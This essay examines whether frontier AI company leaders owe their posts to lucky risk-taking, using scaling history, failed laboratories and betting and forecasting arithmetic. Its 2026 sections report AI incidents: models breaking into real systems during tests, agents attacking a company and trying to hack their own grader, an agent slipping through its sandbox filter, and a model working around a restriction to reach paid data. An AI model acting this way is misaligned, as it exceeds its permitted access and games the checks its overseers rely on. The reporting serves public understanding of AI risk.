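| Zuckerberg | Refusing Yahoo's offer of $1 billion for Facebook in 2006; buying Instagram | Virtual reality, which lost about $58 billion from 2021 to 2024, according to Meta's annual reports | Facebook was growing fast, but earlier social networks had already faded | Founded Facebook in 2004 and kept control of the votes |

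### How they got their posts

Most leaders of frontier AI companies were already running them when their bets succeeded, rather than being promoted to the top afterwards. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive three years before ChatGPT came out, and Amodei and Hassabis started laboratories that hardly anyone outside the field had heard of. Their success turned a job running a small laboratory into one of the most powerful jobs in business. If these leaders owe their power to luck, it was luck in how their companies fared, so they should be compared with the heads of less successful laboratories, not with managers whom a board passed over.

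Altman's earlier career does not fit well with the idea that results decide who rises. Loopt raised about $30 million and sold for $43 million in 2012, a disappointing result for a venture-backed company. In an October 2025 interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, Altman said he had not been a good chief executive before OpenAI. Y Combinator's founder, Paul Graham, nevertheless chose him to run the programme in 2014. Graham knew Altman well and evidently judged him on something other than Loopt's outcome.

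Musk's record fits the description best. SpaceX's first three launches failed, and Musk has said that the company could not have survived a fourth failure. The fourth rocket reached orbit in September 2008, when Tesla was also close to running out of money. Musk gave each company a one in ten chance, but he named those odds after both had succeeded, and long odds make a better story. The companies' chances weren't independent, since the same fortune was keeping both alive. If they had been, and Musk's odds were right, only one person in a hundred who tried both would have succeeded twice. SpaceX has since landed hundreds of boosters, so skill clearly accounts for much of its later success. But Musk was in a position to start an AI company in 2023 because of his success with rockets and cars, which is only indirect evidence of good judgement about AI.

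Zuckerberg could lose $58 billion on virtual reality and stay in charge of Meta because his shares carry a majority of the votes, so the board cannot remove him for a bad bet. He resembles the simulated firms that keep their first draw of luck for life, since Facebook's early success still determines who runs Meta's AI work, whatever happened afterwards.

*The AGI Chronicles*, a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, describes Hassabis as right about AlphaFold, which won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but deeply sceptical of the approach to language models that Altman and Amodei favoured (as reported in VandeHei, 2026, *How to think about the AI gods*). Google still put him in charge of its combined AI research in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had shown that this approach worked, although selection based strictly on results would have chosen someone else.

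Results may have counted for more in 2026. Nolan reports that when Hassabis stepped back, Google's next flagship model was months late and several leading researchers had left. The company presented the change as the formal end of his gradual move away from management, and both explanations could be true. His successor, Kavukcuoglu, rose through the company, so Google DeepMind is the only laboratory discussed here whose current head got the job in the way that studies of executive promotion describe. That route did not require him to make a large personal gamble.

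### Was scaling a lucky guess?

OpenAI and Anthropic's most important bet is scaling, which means improving a language model mainly by making it larger and training it on more text with more computing power. In his a16z interview, Altman said OpenAI felt it had "stumbled on" a giant secret when it found the scaling laws, which describe how steadily models improve with scale. He remembered thinking, "We're probably never gonna get that lucky again."

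Altman says OpenAI did not set out to build language models. In Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, another interview from 2025, he describes the early team as about fourteen people looking at whiteboards, with strong convictions and no real plan. They tried to build systems that could play video games and control a robot hand. One person became interested in language models, and a team later formed around the idea.

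Altman told a16z that a good research culture is much more like a seed investment firm, which puts small sums into many very young companies, than like a company that makes products. Suppose a laboratory has five research projects, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough is 67 per cent, so the laboratory's success is much less surprising than that of the particular project that worked. The laboratory's success is some evidence that its leaders could keep several projects going and recognise a winner, but little evidence that they knew which one it would be.

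Scaling became much more predictable in January 2020, when Jared Kaplan and nine co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next piece of text. The error fell smoothly, by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in computing power, and similar trends held over ranges of up to seven factors of ten. A laboratory could now estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying to train it.

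Later models confirmed the forecast in outline, though it was wrong in some details. A few months after the paper, OpenAI released GPT-3, which was about a hundred times as large as its predecessor. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the original recipe used too little text for the size of the models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described how the company had accurately predicted that model's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

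A sceptic in 2019 could reasonably have thought that the trend would soon stop. Suppose the sceptic gave a 20 per cent chance that scaling was a real regularity, and thought each further tenfold increase had a 95 per cent chance of bringing the expected improvement if it was, and a 50 per cent chance if it wasn't. Each success multiplies the odds of a real regularity by 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.5), so four successes should have raised the sceptic's estimate from 20 to 77 per cent.

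Betting on scaling was therefore much more of a gamble in 2018 than in 2021. Altman recalled that "the field hated it so much" and that investors did too. Some investors told him he was doing it all wrong, and he replied that he didn't really care and they shouldn't invest (Mollman, 2023, *Sam Altman lists the startup rules ChatGPT maker OpenAI broke*). That sounds like courage now, but many founders whose companies later collapsed presumably told doubtful investors much the same thing.

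Amodei's bet looks more calculated. He had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, an article from the investment site Inter Capital. It lists seven founders of Anthropic, four of whom were among the ten people who wrote the scaling paper: Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei. When they left to start a company that would depend on scaling, they had better information about scaling's prospects than almost anyone else. They could still have failed to raise the money or lost to a larger rival, but their main technical assumption was based on a measured trend.

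However, the scaling laws only predicted errors in guessing text, and nobody had a formula for turning fewer errors into a product. Altman told Sequoia that OpenAI could not work out what to do with GPT-3. In 2020 the company let others build on the model, hoping they would find a use for it. The only real businesses Altman remembered from that time used it to write advertising copy. But OpenAI noticed that people loved talking to the model on a test page, even though it was bad at conversation, and this eventually led to ChatGPT. The demand counts as luck because OpenAI could not have foreseen it when it placed its bet, although noticing it and acting on it took skill.

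Mollman also quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI went against all of Y Combinator's advice. The company took four and a half years to launch a product and had no idea who its customers would be. The advice could be right for 99 companies in 100 even if the hundredth ignored it and became the most valuable of them all, so OpenAI's success doesn't show that the advice was bad.

Altman no longer thinks OpenAI's good fortune ended with the scaling laws. He told a16z that he had also expected no further breakthroughs after reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, but breakthroughs kept coming. He suggested that a really fundamental discovery may always feel like this because it keeps working. If so, the later successes are a great many tests of the discovery, but closer to a single test of the people who made the first bet.

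In the same interview, Altman described OpenAI's spending on data centres as "a very aggressive infrastructure bet" that needed the support of much of the industry. He said the company would not be so aggressive if today's models were all it had, but that it can see a year or two ahead. This risk differs from that of the early research. A seed investor who loses one stake still has the others, while a company that puts most of its money into data centres has to be right about demand. An outsider can't tell whether Altman's greater confidence comes from better information or from past success.

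### The laboratories that did not make it

The best place to look for unlucky counterparts of these leaders is at AI companies from the same period that failed or were absorbed by larger ones.

| Company | Founded | Bet | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious | 2010 | AI modelled on the human brain, with money from Musk and Zuckerberg | A company owned by Alphabet bought it in 2022 for a reported $100 million |
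| Element AI | 2016 | AI tools for other businesses | The software company ServiceNow bought it in 2020 |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Chatbots that play characters and keep people company | Google took back its founders in 2024, and it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 |
| Inflection AI | 2022 | A personal assistant built on its own large models | Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | AI that operates ordinary software | Amazon hired its founders and much of its team in 2024 |

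Vicarious was founded in the same year as DeepMind, also to build general intelligence, and attracted some of the same investors. In 2010 an outsider would have struggled to tell which had the better idea. Believing in scaling was neither enough for success nor necessary for keeping a powerful post. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all believed in large language models but did not succeed. Hassabis doubted the approach and stayed at the head of a leading laboratory because Google could pay to catch up.

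The later companies, however, made a somewhat different bet from OpenAI's. By 2022 the scaling results were public, so the technical risk was smaller, but rivals with more money were already training larger models. A fair comparison would require laboratories that bet on scaling before 2020 and lost, and there were very few because hardly anyone made that bet.

It can be hard to say who lost a gamble, as the history of Character.AI shows. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company after leaving Google, which had declined to release their chatbot. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hired both men back. Investors had once valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion, and it later faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used it. Futurism reported its bankruptcy in October 2026, and in early December the company announced that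 a buyer had bid a little over $32 million for its platform at auction. Shazeer had meanwhile become a leader of Google's work on its Gemini models and then moved to OpenAI, as Nolan mentions.

Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman likewise went on to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. These people lost their bets, in that their companies did not become independent giants, but they did not vanish as the losers of the coin game do. Large companies want experienced AI researchers so badly that a failed founder can move straight into another senior post. This weakens the case that only the lucky are left. It also means AI founders have less to fear from failure than most entrepreneurs, so even cautious people have a reason to gamble.

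Caution also did less damage than one might expect. Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and chose not to release it, giving up the chance to be first. It still became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

The list of failures has the same weakness as a list of successes, because it contains only companies famous enough for people to remember. Nobody has counted all the AI laboratories founded since 2010, recorded how risky each one's plan was at the start, and compared the leaders of those that survived with the leaders of the rest.

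### Selection by belief

AI leaders may be unusual in their beliefs as well as their luck. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of AI more intelligent than humans, think that beliefs strongly influenced who came to lead these companies. In *Making Sense of the Death Race* (2025), they recall that some people already worried in 2015 that controlling such an AI might be as difficult as launching a rocket. They write that none of those people founded OpenAI, and that the AI companies' founders had heard the arguments and found some way to convince themselves that things would be fine.

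This kind of selection happens before any bet has paid off, so it would give the industry optimistic leaders even if every success came from skill. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several groups can each start a project on their own, and each has to estimate whether it would do more good than harm, the group that goes ahead is likely to have overestimated the benefits, even if all of them mean well.

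Suppose a project's true value to the world is −1, so nobody should start it. Each group estimates that value with an independent error, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A group goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. This requires an error of more than +1, which has a probability of 16 per cent.

| Groups that could start the project | Chance that at least one does |
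|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

The groups that go ahead estimate the project's value at about +0.5 on average, so their members sincerely believe they are doing good. If the true value were +1 instead, at least one of the twenty groups would be practically certain to start the project. An observer who initially thought the two values equally likely should therefore raise the probability that the project was worthwhile only from 50 to 51 per cent on hearing that a group had started it. So the fact that somebody has founded an AI company is almost no evidence that founding one was wise.

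The curse is weaker when groups share information or make the same mistakes. If all twenty relied on the same expert's estimate, the chance that any of them would start the project would fall back to 16 per cent. The curse also does harm only if the project is a bad idea, and the founders and their critics disagree about whether it is.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the head of any bold new company tends to overestimate its chances, because people who judge those chances more soberly are less likely to try. They do not think that luck or temperament makes AI leaders special, and they deny that there are "especially reckless people at the helm". They think AI differs from other ventures in how much worse a failure would be.

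They also think that people in the industry have grown used to danger. Anaesthetists once did too, though nobody had selected them for boldness. For more than two decades they accepted a death rate about a hundred times the later rate, partly because it looked low next to the risks of surgery. A simple set of monitoring standards brought it down in the 1980s. If AI researchers have adapted in the same way, replacing a few leaders would change little, because their successors would come from the same field.

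This account is closer to the lucky risk-taker thesis than it seems, because both imply that founders are more optimistic or bolder than the general public. They differ in how they expect the most successful founders to compare with the others, which nobody has measured. If people become founders because of their beliefs, the founders of Inflection and Vicarious should be as optimistic as those of OpenAI. The leaders of the most successful companies should have taken bigger risks than the others if they rose through lucky gambles.

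### Warnings before the companies existed

Several founders gave early warnings about AI, which complicates the idea that people who saw the danger stayed away. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, collects evidence of these warnings in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), a reply to claims that AI companies talk about catastrophe to promote their products. In October 2013, before OpenAI and Anthropic existed and before Amodei worked in technology, he took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about the risks of superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said in a podcast that he worked mainly on safety, and he talked about his fear of an arms race between AI developers and his hope that they could be persuaded to cooperate.

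The others have made similar public statements, some of which Yudkowsky and Soares quote. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons years before he founded xAI.

These records rule out the theory that the founders invented the danger once they had something to sell. They are weaker evidence against the idea of selection by belief, because someone can take a danger seriously and still underestimate it. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is far too low.

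Amodei's estimate does not look low next to other researchers' estimates, though. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no ties to a company. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The comparison is rough because Amodei's figure covers a wider range of disasters, but it does not suggest that Anthropic's leader is unusually complacent for the field.

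Some of those who left the companies are much more pessimistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 80 per cent. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI and left in 2021, has spoken of even odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level. We would expect this pattern if the most worried employees left and the less worried stayed. But Alexander chose these examples because they had raised the alarm, so his list would leave out people who resigned for unrelated reasons, such as boredom.

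The decision to found an AI company may depend less on how dangerous people think AI is than on how much they think they can affect the danger. Suppose one researcher thinks that AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a careful new company could reduce this to 28 per cent. Another puts the chance at 5 per cent and thinks a new company would make no difference. The first researcher has the better reason to found a company, despite being far more worried. ABC News reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to put more emphasis on safety. According to VandeHei, Amodei has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard, who pressed for an American atomic bomb because he feared that Nazi Germany would build one first.

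Musk gave a different reason for joining the AI race and did not claim to be making AI safer. "I'd rather be a participant," he said in 2025, having concluded that AI would arrive whether or not he worked on it.

If founders rate their own influence highly, the unilateralist's curse applies to that estimate too. Twenty people might consider whether their company would make AI safer, and whoever most overestimates the benefit is the most likely to start one. The estimate is also very hard to check, because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without Anthropic. Amodei's warnings before he had a company are good evidence that he was sincere, but they can't show that he was right about the effect of founding one.

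### What five careers can show

Even if all five leaders had clearly risen through lucky gambles, the share of lucky gamblers among all the people who could have ended up leading such companies would still be very uncertain. If only 55 per cent of those people were lucky gamblers, and the five leaders were a random sample of them, all five would be lucky gamblers one time in twenty.

The five careers also overlap, so they provide less evidence than five separate ones would. Altman and Amodei worked at the same company and profited from the same discovery. Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and invested early in DeepMind. If these links leave only about three independent cases, the 55 per cent figure falls to 37 per cent.

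Nearly everyone who founds a technology company makes a big bet with uncertain odds. OpenAI's founders did, but so did the founders of Vicarious and Inflection, which were less successful. A big bet in a successful leader's past is therefore almost no evidence that success favours gamblers.

Much of what is known about the odds also comes from the winners' later accounts. Altman's remark about luck is unusually frank, but he made it ten years after OpenAI began, to investors who had already done well out of the company. The scaling paper and the record of the 2013 debate are more reliable because they were written before anyone could have known how things would turn out.

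The careers of Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu show that not every leader of a frontier laboratory got there by betting on the approach that won. Musk's career shows that a fortune from risky ventures in other industries can buy a leading position in AI. But biographies of successful people, however many there are, cannot show whether these leaders take more risk than people who tried and did not succeed.

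## Would such a filter make an AI catastrophe more likely?

If AI killed humanity, the people who run AI companies would die too, so even a selfish leader has a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe, however they got the job. Tobacco executives, by contrast, can grow rich from other people's illnesses.

This argument is right about what leaders want, but leaders act on their own estimates of the danger. Suppose a leader gains 5 points if the release of a powerful model succeeds and loses 100 if it causes a catastrophe. Releasing it looks worthwhile if they put the chance of catastrophe below 5 ÷ (5 + 100), or about 4.8 per cent. If the true chance is 10 per cent, a leader who knows this will refuse. A leader who wants to live just as much but thinks the chance is 1 per cent will go ahead, expecting to gain about 4 points on average, when the release actually loses an average of 5.5. The loss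 from a catastrophe would have to be almost five times as large to deter the second leader.

A filter that promotes lucky gamblers would do harm by selecting leaders who underestimate risk. The overconfident winners in Goel and Thakor's model underestimate how likely the worst outcomes are. Someone who has beaten long odds several times and taken the credit may also come to think that the odds don't apply to them. People can make either error even if they want to live. Risk-tolerant leaders would recognise a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe as 10 per cent, and although they might accept more danger than most people, they would still take their own survival into account. The wish to survive therefore restrains people who knowingly take risks more than it restrains people who don't notice that they are taking one.

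The argument also has a gap unrelated to luck, since a leader's own life is only one of those at risk. Climbers on Everest accept roughly a 1 per cent chance of their own death. A leader who accepted the same chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would also be accepting, on average, about 80 million other deaths.

### What five safe launches show

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far gives only weak support to leaders who think the danger is small. Suppose that every launch of a new model carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster. After five launches each, 59 per cent of companies (0.9⁵) would have a clean record. If launches carried no danger, all of them would. A clean record therefore favours "no danger" over "10 per cent each" by only about 1.7 to 1. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of "no danger" at 63 per cent.

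| Chance of disaster at each launch | Companies with a clean record after five launches | How far a clean record favours "no danger" | Safe launches needed to favour it by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1.05 to 1 | 299 |
| 10% | 59% | 1.7 to 1 | 29 |
| 30% | 17% | 5.9 to 1 | 9 |

A leader who takes too much credit for this record will underestimate the danger. Each safe launch should multiply the odds that there was no danger, rather than a 10 per cent risk at each launch, by 1.11 (1 ÷ 0.9). A leader who multiplies them by 1.5 instead will be 88 per cent sure after five safe launches that there was never any danger.

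The calculation also assumes that every launch tests the same thing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the models of 2023 were not powerful enough to act coherently in the world as agents. If so, releasing them could not have led to a loss of control, and their safe release is no evidence that models capable of causing one are safe.

A company also can't be sure that its record is clean. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some others. In August it found a fourth break-in, which had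 happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Some philosophers think the ratio should be 1 to 1, rather than 1.7 to 1, when the disaster would kill everyone. Nobody would be left to observe a failure, so every observer sees a clean record, however great the danger was. This effect is called the anthropic shadow. A commenter on *on the adolescence of technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, doubts that it is real. The doubt is reasonable, because a prisoner who survives a firing squad learns something about whether the guns were loaded, even though he could have learned nothing if he had died. The dispute makes little difference here, since even 1.7 to 1 is weak evidence.

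### Bets that a company can lose

Almost all the gambles in AI leaders' careers were ones they could recover from losing. OpenAI's early work on robotics disappointed, and the company moved on to other work. A founder turned down by one investor can ask another. This kind of work rewards people who try things quickly, watch what breaks and fix it, but that habit is dangerous when nobody can recover from the first serious failure.

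Rau and colleagues found that chief executives exposed to pollution before birth ran daily operations well but did worse with borrowing and acquisitions. That seems to fit this worry, but it applies only loosely to AI catastrophe, because companies usually survive a bad acquisition and can learn from it, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of extinction from a slightly lower share price. At most, the finding is a reason not to treat a good commercial record as evidence of good judgement about catastrophes.

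Many decisions about AI could cause harm somewhere between that of a bad product and the end of the world. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that other people have downloaded. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be terrible, but people would survive and could learn from it. If such an event is likely to come before anything worse, a lucky leader's low estimate of the risk may be corrected in time.

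### Never staking everything

Scott Alexander made a more general case against the final gamble in his 2023 essay *Kelly Bets on Civilization*. He agreed that technology is a great bet and that excessive fear of it has done people great harm, for example by holding back nuclear power. But a bettor following the Kelly criterion never stakes everything, even on a very good bet, and he thought building a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything.

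Suppose that people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. About five succeed, and the world is probably much richer despite some terrible accidents. If each technology instead has an even chance of killing everyone, the situation resembles the coin game described earlier, except that a single loss leaves nobody to bet again. The chance of surviving all ten is one in 1,024.

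Readers have objected that the Kelly criterion is a rule for making money grow rather than a requirement of rationality, and that someone who values every extra dollar equally should ignore it. Taken literally, it would also prohibit far too much. It uses the logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no benefit could justify any chance of total ruin, even one in a trillion. Alexander did not go that far, and accepted that every new technology carries some minute risk of ruin. His argument therefore depends on the chance of ruin being substantial, which the mathematics of betting cannot establish. If each of the ten technologies had a 1 per cent chance of ending everything, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten.

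A better objection is that refusing to build AI is also a gamble, because AI might prevent other disasters. For example, suppose humanity faces a 20 per cent chance of some other catastrophe over the next century, and AI would halve it. If AI itself carries a 5 per cent risk, building it lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 20 to 14.5 per cent. If AI carries a 15 per cent risk, building it raises the total to 23.5 per cent. The two choices are equally risky when the risk from AI is about 11 per cent, so the decision depends on an estimate of that risk, which a lucky leader may get wrong. There is also a third option of building AI more slowly, which might lower its risk and still deliver most of the benefit.

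Other readers replied that AI research consists of thousands of small bets rather than a single one, and that the Kelly criterion allows people to raise their stakes as they win. That works if small bets can fail in small ways that give a warning. Frequent minor accidents would give much more warning than five clean launches do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls it a mistake to think of building AI as rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people train, test and restrain their models. He writes that people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

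Amodei is surely right that care makes some difference. But if the danger depends on the skill of the people in charge, it matters more whether they got their positions through skill or luck. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That is a serious commitment, but it protects people only if Anthropic's leaders would recognise that situation.

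### What the companies did in 2026

The events of 2026 partly test whether luck has filled the top posts with people who underestimate danger. If it has, those people would probably treat accidents that happen to do little harm as successes, as most people did in the near-miss experiments, and resist calls to slow down.

In July, the public learned that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei says they also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. He admits that the attack is easy to dismiss because it hurt no one and did little economic damage. But he argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. This is the cautious way to interpret a near miss, because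 it treats the incident as a disaster that almost happened.

OpenAI halted development of its models in July, after the attack became public, and again in September, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company shifted resources towards safety. In the September incident, an agent found a gap in its test environment's network filter and reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm within fifteen minutes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). OpenAI decided to abandon that training run, although it had already penalised such escapes, and to begin a new one with more safeguards. The company expects to have to pause again.

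According to the same report, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the company's incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic could have blamed only the wrongly configured test environment if it had wanted to explain the incidents away.

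More incidents followed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the cyber skills of a Claude model with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach paid data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

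Accidents occurred in nine of the 43 runs, or 21 per cent. A company can learn far more from accidents that common than from the absence of a catastrophe, although the models in these runs lacked the usual safeguards of the versions customers use.

The leaders also asked for limits on themselves. On 12 September, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed on social media (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with each further step requiring proof of adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build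 superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

None of this looks like the behavior of people who think they cannot lose, but some of it required little sacrifice. The only one of his three steps that Amodei would take without waiting for other companies or governments is giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the November proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he asked everyone to slow down. A leader who thought the danger was low might make the same request, since a shared slowdown would suit whoever is ahead.

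The companies also kept building. The November proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei's greatest worry in September was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Yet EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that, by a November measure, new versions of Anthropic's models were arriving at twice the historical rate. In June, Claude was already responsible for more than 80 per cent of the code the company accepted. This is consistent with Amodei's earlier statement that pacing does not mean halting, but it means the public has yet to see much of the slowdown.

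The pauses are better evidence than the essays because the companies had to give something up. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and a company does not lightly discard a training run. The pauses are evidence against the idea that these leaders ignore near misses. They are weaker evidence about how leaders act without public scrutiny, because they followed incidents that had made headlines and brought pressure from lawmakers. Without a comparison group, it is also unclear whether leaders who had risen without lucky gambles would have done the same or slowed down two years earlier.

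### Would more cautious leaders act differently?

Competition may leave leaders so little choice that their temperament hardly matters. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, it loses customers and influence while the danger remains much the same, so stopping would not help its leader survive. Amodei considers a pause infeasible partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Condon reports that President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China.

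An episode from OpenAI's early years supports this view. In 2017 Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who gave executives a presentation on how to avert a catastrophic arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories. Hedley told *The New Yorker*, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that Brockman kept returning to the question "How do we win?" Amodei, who led the more cautious side, later left. By 2026 he was running a rival company, which Karpf describes as winning the race, while Brockman, still a leader of OpenAI, was proposing limits for everyone.

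Other people also restrain the leaders. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking for help to pace development. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* connects this to the dilemma of leaders who fear the race they are trying to win. Boards can dismiss a reckless chief executive, and governments can pass laws.

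These pressures narrow a leader's choices but do not remove them. OpenAI paused twice and Anthropic reassigned 150 engineers, and neither company collapsed. The people who could restrain a leader also have limited power or may not use it. No board can easily overrule Musk or Zuckerberg, and employees who resign in protest leave behind colleagues who are less worried on average.

The leaders also partly create the race themselves, since each hurries because the others do. A filter that affected all of them would therefore put more pressure on every company. Suppose a shared limit works only if the heads of four companies all accept it. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting, all four accept 66 per cent of the time. If each has a 70 per cent chance, all four accept only 24 per cent of the time. A modest change in the typical leader can thus greatly change the chance that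 the industry slows down, even though no leader could slow it alone.

The harm the filter does depends on how visible the danger is. If a model plainly has a 50 per cent chance of escaping control, even an overconfident leader will probably stop. If the true chance is one in a million, stopping gains almost nothing. In the earlier example, the leader's error mattered because the true chance was 10 per cent, which was high enough to make the release a mistake but low enough for an optimist to miss.

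A taste for commercial risk might even help prevent a catastrophe. Pausing a training run while rivals continue puts the company's lead at risk, and a timid chief executive might not dare to do it. The most useful leader in that situation would be willing to risk losing money but very cautious about anything that could end the world. Promotion by results does not select for that combination, because a commercial record can show how someone handles commercial risk but not how they handle catastrophic risk.

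## How can a risk-taker's record be judged fairly?

A board can judge a candidate on more than how their bets turned out. Sornette and colleagues propose three measures of merit: the raw outcome, the outcome adjusted for risk, and a forward-looking measure of how well someone or something could adapt to new circumstances. The raw outcome is good enough in chess, where skill and success are closely linked. In business, it is the easiest of the three to obtain but often the most misleading.

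### Writing down the forecast first

Before a result is known, decision-makers can write down what they expect, why, which alternatives they rejected, and how likely they think success is. A reviewer who has not heard the outcome can then judge the reasoning without outcome bias. The record also stops people from misremembering the odds afterwards.

A company can also score the probabilities, using a method the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

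Suppose two managers forecast the same ten projects, of which seven succeed. One gave every project a 70 per cent chance and the other gave every project 95 per cent. Their average scores are:

(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21

(7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 = 0.27

The overoptimistic manager would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time. If each manager had run these projects, their results would have been identical and only their forecasts would have differed.

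The method needs many forecasts, however. If every project really has a 70 per cent chance, the overoptimistic manager can still get the better score by luck:

| Number of forecasts | Chance that the overoptimistic manager scores better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

A chief executive who makes three enormous bets in a career is in the second row. Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to score. In every year without a catastrophe, a leader who puts the yearly chance of one at 0.1 per cent will score better than a leader who puts it at 10 per cent, whichever of them is right.

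Leaders can make smaller forecasts along the way, for example about a new model's cost, launch date and test results. That would soon produce dozens of forecasts to score, but someone who is good at predicting launch dates may not be good at predicting catastrophes.

There is decent evidence that scoring people on many questions identifies real skill. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) describes a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. About 70 per cent of the forecasters who finished in the top 2 per cent one year did so again the next. This may be partly because the organisers put the best forecasters together in teams.

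Forecasters get the best Brier score on average by stating what they believe, but this incentive to be honest no longer works if the company promotes whoever scores best. Exaggerating a forecast then becomes a gamble that may win the promotion, as the first row of the table shows. Using the scores to rule out bad forecasters is safer than using them to pick the best one.

### Asking what happened to everyone else

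Comparing a risk-taker's results with those of others who faced the same events removes much of the luck they shared. Gompers and colleagues' study of founders supports this method, because it found that founders who beat others from the same industry and year tended to do so again.

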